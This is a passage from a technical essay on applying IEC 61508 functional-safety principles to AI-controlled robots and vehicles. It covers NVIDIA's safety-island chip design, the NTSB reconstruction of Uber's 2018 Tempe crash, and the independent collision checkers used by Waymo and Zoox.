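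The same reasoning makes Ripple unattractive as a safety measure. If the monitor's timing depended on Ripple, the scheduler and the modified software that runs the language model would both need a SIL. Ripple would be better used to reduce unnecessary stops, with protection left to the watchdog.

### NVIDIA's chip with a safety island

A chip maker can avoid much of this by putting a second, smaller computer, called a safety island, on the same chip. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes it as a set of dedicated cores that detect faults, supervise watchdogs and manage the change to an emergency state.

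NVIDIA offers this arrangement in IGX Thor, a computer for industrial robots. According to its product brief of February 2026, the island has duplicated processors and its own memory, power supply line and clocks. A safety microcontroller on the circuit board, outside the main chip, also monitors for faults. A diagram in the brief uses the terms of IEC 61508 and shows the EUC control system running under Linux on the main cores and the GPU, while safety functions run on the island and the microcontroller.

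On the warehouse robot, the navigation network would run on the GPU and the speed monitor on the island. IGX Thor's GPU and main cores share its main memory, which has the same rated speed as the DGX Spark's, 273 GB/s. A language model could therefore slow safety software on the main cores, much as one slowed Zhang and Ma's robot tasks. It should not slow a monitor that fits entirely in the island's own memory, but the brief has no timing measurements to confirm this.

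NVIDIA also sells a version with a hypervisor, which runs Linux in one partition and QNX, a real-time operating system, in another. This lets safety software use the powerful main cores. To limit interference, the chip has memory protection units for the cores and the GPU, firewalls on its internal network, and a watchdog for GPU programs. A developer who puts the speed monitor in the QNX partition would still have to measure how the GPU's memory traffic affects the monitor.

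NVIDIA claims that its development processes are compatible with SIL 3 and that, for random hardware failures, the chip is compatible with SIL 2 and the island with SIL 3. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland has issued an inspection report, but neither the report nor the claimed levels amount to approval of a complete robot. According to NVIDIA, a robot maker first has the integration inspected by NVIDIA's accredited laboratory, then takes the resulting certificate to an independent certifier for the final decision. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is going through this process. The document that explains how to use the chip in a safety system is available only under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders cannot examine the argument for non-interference.

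European researchers have published more of their designs. Agirre, Yarza and Abella propose three arrangements for an earlier NVIDIA chip, the Jetson Orin, each adding safety measures to the one before. They took the idea from a scheme for electronic throttles in cars, in which one layer of software runs the engine, another checks its behaviour, and a third checks the computer. Agirre and Abella also worked on SAFEXPLAIN, a European project on neural networks in critical systems. The Barcelona supercomputing centre BSC, which took part, said that certification experts from the company exida and outside assessors would review the results. The deliverables and papers listed in CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* include safety patterns and case studies, but no assessor's verdict.

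### Unsafe commands from an isolated network

Perfect isolation would guarantee that the network cannot change the speed monitor's 1.5 m/s limit or delay the monitor's action. The network could still drive the robot off a loading dock at 1.4 m/s, because a safety function protects people only from the hazards it was designed to address. Usage level D in TR 5469 therefore requires behaviour control as well as segregation.

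NVIDIA's example for IGX Thor shows how an isolated safety function can have an unsafe result even when it works as designed. An autonomous forklift loads trailers, where its onboard sensors repeatedly misidentify cargo and walls as obstacles. A neural network therefore uses warehouse cameras to detect people in the loading area and sends the result to a simple program on the safety island. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the network detects nobody in the loading area, the program temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard protection.

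If the network misses a worker, the program on the island receives a false report and switches off the protection. This can happen without any memory corruption or missed deadline. NVIDIA reduces the danger by combining several camera views, discarding old reports, and restoring the onboard protection when the images differ from the training data or a camera is blocked. TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept. But the network now helps decide whether a safety function operates, so it is part of the safety-related system. The network's maker therefore needs evidence of how often it misses people, which the boundary between the GPU and the island cannot provide.

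### The cost of a second computer

A separate microcontroller for the speed monitor avoids the shared cache, the shared memory and the hypervisor. Electronic Design describes hardware separation as the most thorough method, since interference can then travel only over the communication link between the processors. The 61508 Association calls process plants "interfaced" if their control and safety computers are separate but connected by a simple data link, and "air-gapped" if there is no link. The robot's maker could choose either, depending on whether the navigation network needs the monitor's speed reading.

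A separate microcontroller adds parts, wiring and another program to maintain. Sharing a chip adds engineering work instead, and saves money only if the maker sells enough robots. For example, if a microcontroller costs €40 per robot, and certifying the partitions and proving the timing costs €400,000, sharing becomes cheaper after 10,000 robots. A maker that sells 200 a year would need 50 years to recover the money.

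Updating the network could change that figure. Retraining it without changing its design leaves its memory traffic almost the same, because each pass still reads the same number of weights. Replacing it with a larger network changes the traffic, and the maker would have to repeat the timing analysis for a monitor on the shared cores. A monitor on a separate microcontroller doesn't need this analysis, however large the network becomes.

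Sharing a computer makes more sense when the safety function needs more computing power than a small microcontroller has, for example to process three-dimensional images. It is hard to justify for a speed monitor. NVIDIA's design includes a separate microcontroller, and its safety island is almost a second computer. But Larrucea Ortube cautions that the cores of an ordinary multicore chip sit close together and share power and timing, so nobody can assume that they fail independently. The island's separate supply line and clocks reduce this risk, but overheating or physical damage could still affect the whole chip.

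### Changes in the third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 seems likely to refine the guidance on interference without changing the basic rule. The 2025 draft of Part 3 keeps Annex F informative, with sections on spatial independence, temporal independence and supporting software. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by the technology consultancy Gofore, reports that the techniques for preventing interference on shared hardware have been updated, but the list of significant changes in IEC's catalogue entry for Part 3 does not mention this update.

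Part 2, which covers hardware and whole systems, may matter more when a neural network and a safety function share a chip. The IEC draft adds a mandatory annex on analysing common-cause failures, which would apply to shared power supplies and clocks, and moves the material on semiconductors to a new Part 2-1.

The draft describes two ways to send safety data. With a "white channel", developers build the entire link to the standard. With a "black channel", they use an ordinary, untrusted link, such as a warehouse's wireless network, and put all the checks at the two ends. A remote stop button might send the robot a numbered message with a checksum every 50 ms, and the robot would stop if no valid message arrived for 200 ms. The wireless equipment then needs no SIL. The 2010 edition already has requirements for data communication in the same clause, 7.4.11, so the new edition may differ mostly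 in detail, although Gofore presents the black channel as something it brings in from separate standards.

The same idea could reduce the amount of certified software on a shared chip. If the speed monitor and the safety microcontroller themselves number and check the messages between them, the code that carries the messages can be ordinary software, because a lost or altered message leads to a stop. The hypervisor would still need its SIL because it protects the monitor's memory.

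Gofore also expects the third edition to start to address how makers of mobile machines can use complex equipment developed under ISO 26262, the automotive standard. That would help robot makers who want to use IGX Thor, because NVIDIA first developed its safety technology for cars.

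## The 2018 Tempe crash and the car's own emergency braking

NVIDIA's forklift concept switches off a machine's onboard protection while a network detects nobody nearby. Uber's test cars in 2018 also had their factory emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. On 18 March that year, one of them killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

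Road vehicles fall under ISO 26262, which evolved from IEC 61508 (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*). Applying IEC 61508's concepts to the crash is therefore an analogy, and Uber had no duty to meet the four conditions for a control system that is not designated as safety-related.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own radars, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) at night on a lit road. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

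| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | alternately vehicle and unknown | alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | bicycle | stationary |
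| 2.5 | 45 mph | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the type changed. It kept reclassifying a woman who was walking steadily across the road, so it treated her as a series of new objects and predicted that each would stand still or follow the left lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

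At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the pedestrian, although she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that maneuver was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when this delay began. After the delay, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. If it could not, it only sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres.

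In Tempe the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had slowed somewhat for a planned right turn. The software had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. The table shows the estimated speed at which the car would have reached her if it had started braking then.

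| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching the woman |
|---|---|
| None beyond the existing slowdown (the actual crash) | 39 mph |
| Within Uber's limits, without the delay | about 30 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², but building up at 20 m/s³ | about 22 mph |
| At 9 m/s², reached instantly | stops about 1.5 metres short |

Removing the delay alone would have taken about 9 mph off the impact speed. The limit on how quickly the braking could build up also mattered, because the car would have needed more than a second to reach 7 m/s². The last row is optimistic, since real brakes take time to reach full force. But slowing down would also have made the car arrive later, which might have given the woman time to walk clear.

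### The operator as the remaining protection

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down towards it from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

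The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight of operators and measures against complacency as contributing factors.

The operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. If emergencies arise at random and leave no time to look up, she would miss about a third of them. Even if she responded perfectly to the rest, the risk reduction factor would be about 3. Some of her glances were short, so this may slightly overstate how many she would miss. HSE's usual figure of one missed response in ten is for an operator responding to an alarm, but in Tempe the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

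Until autumn 2017, Uber put two operators in each car. After installing a tablet that made it easier to record events, it moved to one operator per car, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video.

According to research cited by the NTSB, people are worse at noticing failures in automation that seldom fails. This can cancel the benefit of better software. If a new version halves the number of emergencies but operators become twice as likely to miss one, the number of crashes stays the same.

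### Why Volvo's braking was off

The XC90 came with City Safety, which warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked normally when a person drove, but Volvo had enabled Uber to deactivate it automatically whenever Uber's software took over.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, gives two reasons for disabling Volvo's emergency braking, both attributed to the two companies. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent a braking command. False alarms were Uber's reason for delaying its own system's braking, but they were not a stated reason for disabling Volvo's.

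Conflicting commands were a real problem. In Volvo's later simulation of the crash, City Safety started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, while Uber's software was still planning to steer around the woman. A priority rule that favoured the driving software whenever it had a plan could have delayed Volvo's braking by 0.2 seconds.

The heated vessel does not have this problem, because cutting the heater's power is safe and the trip can always override the controller. Braking hard on a road, however, can cause a crash. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix that braked suddenly for a cat, after which several cars ran into it and each other. A rule that always applies the harder braking command would still be simple and would stop the driving software from overriding the protection, but it would cause some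 unnecessary stops.

### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, with different walking speeds and crossing angles for the woman. City Safety warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car slowed enough in 17 variations for the woman to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

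The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it did not test whether City Safety would have recognised a person pushing a bicycle at night, the task Uber's software had failed at. The results are also hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits. According to NTSB, City Safety could avoid or mitigate a collision with a pedestrian at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that at 1.4 seconds. For a pedestrian, the system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph, which would have left about 15 mph.

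Physical tests give some support to Volvo's results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard 2017 XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. In European tests, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment, travelling at up to 37 mph, avoided an adult crossing the road.

City Safety would probably have made this crash much less severe, and quite possibly prevented it. However, 3 collisions in 20 variations do not establish a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.15, because all 20 variations describe one crash. Whether a collision at under 10 mph counts as a failure also depends on whether the safety function is meant to prevent all contact or only deaths.

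### The crash in the terms of IEC 61508

In IEC 61508 terms, the moving car can be read as the equipment under control (EUC), Uber's software as its control system, and City Safety, Volvo's emergency braking system, as the closest thing to a separate safety function. City Safety had its own radar and camera but used the same brakes as Uber's software. Volvo designed it to assist a human driver rather than to protect people from an automated driver.

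City Safety was off whenever Uber's software drove, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) was 1 for every demand the software created. A plant owner would get the same result by bypassing a safety trip whenever the controller was on. Uber's own emergency braking did not make up for the loss of City Safety, and NTSB found that it performed worse in some respects.

The four conditions require the protection to account for foreseeable dangerous failures of the control system. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators told NTSB that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers. The company therefore knew about this hazard, which its software could not anticipate, but relied on the operator to handle it.

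The software caused the crash while working as Uber had designed it, so an analysis limited to faults could have missed the danger. ISO 21448, a car standard published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise without a fault. Ullrich and colleagues agree with earlier work that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 sufficiently addresses the problems specific to AI.

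### Fowler's objection

The safety consultant Derek Fowler argues that in transport the control system itself prevents most accidents, which is a difficulty for this reading. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) uses the example of a busy road, where the traffic is the EUC and the drivers are part of its control system. On many quiet roads, drivers' inclination to avoid hitting people is probably enough to keep the risk to pedestrians tolerable without added protection. Fowler expects the control system to prevent a larger share of accidents as vehicles become automated.

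Fowler also criticises the claim that automated cars will save lives because human error contributes to 85% of road accidents. The claim leaves out the many accidents that drivers prevent. A driving system that never gets tired or distracted could still cause more deaths if it is worse than people at avoiding ordinary dangers.

Fowler argues that IEC 61508 works well for transport if analysts define the EUC broadly, as the flow of traffic. Designers can also designate the control system itself as safety-related. One could conclude that the picture of hazardous equipment with an added protective system fits transport badly, but Fowler does not draw that conclusion.

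If human drivers cause, in round figures, one death per 100 million miles at an average of 30 mph, they cause one death every 3.3 million hours, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The limit for an undesignated control system is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, about 33 times higher. If every dangerous failure led to a death, an undesignated driving system would match human drivers only if separate protection prevented about 97% of those deaths.

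Emergency braking cannot do that, because it does little about side collisions or a car that drives through a red light. If a protective layer addresses a share s of fatal accidents and prevents a fraction e of those, it reduces total deaths by a factor of

1/(1 − se).

With s = 0.5 and e = 0.9, the factor is only 1.8. The driving system would still need a dangerous failure rate of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range. So the objection is right for the car as a whole, and developers cannot make a poor driving system acceptable by adding emergency braking.

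IEC 61508, however, deals with one hazardous event at a time. For the event of hitting somebody straight ahead, the same layer prevents nine deaths in ten. Railways have used this approach for years. *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems* (Fowler and Graebner, 2023) describes how automatic train operation drives the train, while automatic train protection compares the train's speed with the current limit and applies the emergency brakes if it is going too fast. This protection is simpler than a car's because it does not have to recognise a pedestrian.

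The Tempe crash supports both arguments. Uber later replayed the crash with software from September 2018, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. As the objection predicts, this better control system would have prevented the crash with far more time to spare than City Safety. However, Uber had the benefit of hindsight in this test. City Safety was already in the car at the time of the crash, and it could have helped without anyone knowing which mistake Uber's software would make.

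### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, City Safety stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands. The companies had therefore dealt with both obstacles to running the two systems together within nine months of the crash.

According to the NTSB, which system takes priority now depends on the circumstances. This may avoid some dangerous braking, but if the logic that chooses between them can overrule City Safety, it becomes part of the protection and needs the same integrity.

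Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and took into account that people might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

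Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so it can wait longer before deciding whether a hazard is real. The result does not show that Uber could have removed the delay at 45 mph without more false alarms.

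### Separate collision avoidance in current robotaxis

Robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat cannot rely on an operator to brake. An undated Waymo page lists the cars' backups, which include independent collision avoidance systems, second braking and steering systems, and independent power sources. Either braking system can stop the car if the other fails. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026).

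Zoox's robotaxi has a separate collision checker. The Next Web (2026) reports that the checker runs its own perception and can veto a path planned by the main software. The veto gives the checker clear priority over the main software, whereas the brake module in Uber's car had no clear place in the order of priority. After a veto, the car still needs a safe alternative, and an emergency stop may not be safe on a busy road.

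The checker is less independent than the warehouse robot's laser scanner. In the undated job advertisement *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, Zoox describes its collision avoidance system as "parallel and complementary" to the main AI. The system processes raw data from the vehicle's sensors with geometric algorithms and deep learning. The geometric algorithms can detect an obstacle without first classifying it as a pedestrian or a bicycle. But dirt or glare could affect both the checker and the main software if they use the same sensors, and their learned parts may share gaps in their training data.

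Zoox also has a separate system for detecting impacts, which it mentioned in a May 2025 recall. The main software could lose track of a person lying next to a stopped or very slow vehicle, and the vehicle might then drive off. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the impact detector would alert remote staff if a collision had put the person there. This limits further harm after a collision but does not prevent the first impact.

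In August 2026 Zoox published its method for deciding whether its vehicles are safe. The company adds up the estimated risks and follows ISO 26262. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) quotes Zoox acknowledging that a measure based on severity and likelihood is not sufficient for rare collision avoidance scenarios. Zoox therefore tests these scenarios separately in simulation, where the robotaxi must do at least as well as a nominal human driver.

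Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that Zoox's method is its own, not an independent certification. Zoox says that 3 million miles of driving give it high confidence in its predictions. That may be enough to check predictions about minor collisions, but it is weak evidence about deaths. Even with no deaths, 3 million miles would show only that the death rate is at most one per million miles, at 95% confidence. That limit is 100 times the round figure for human drivers above. Showing that the cars match the human figure from driving records alone would take about 300 million miles without a death.
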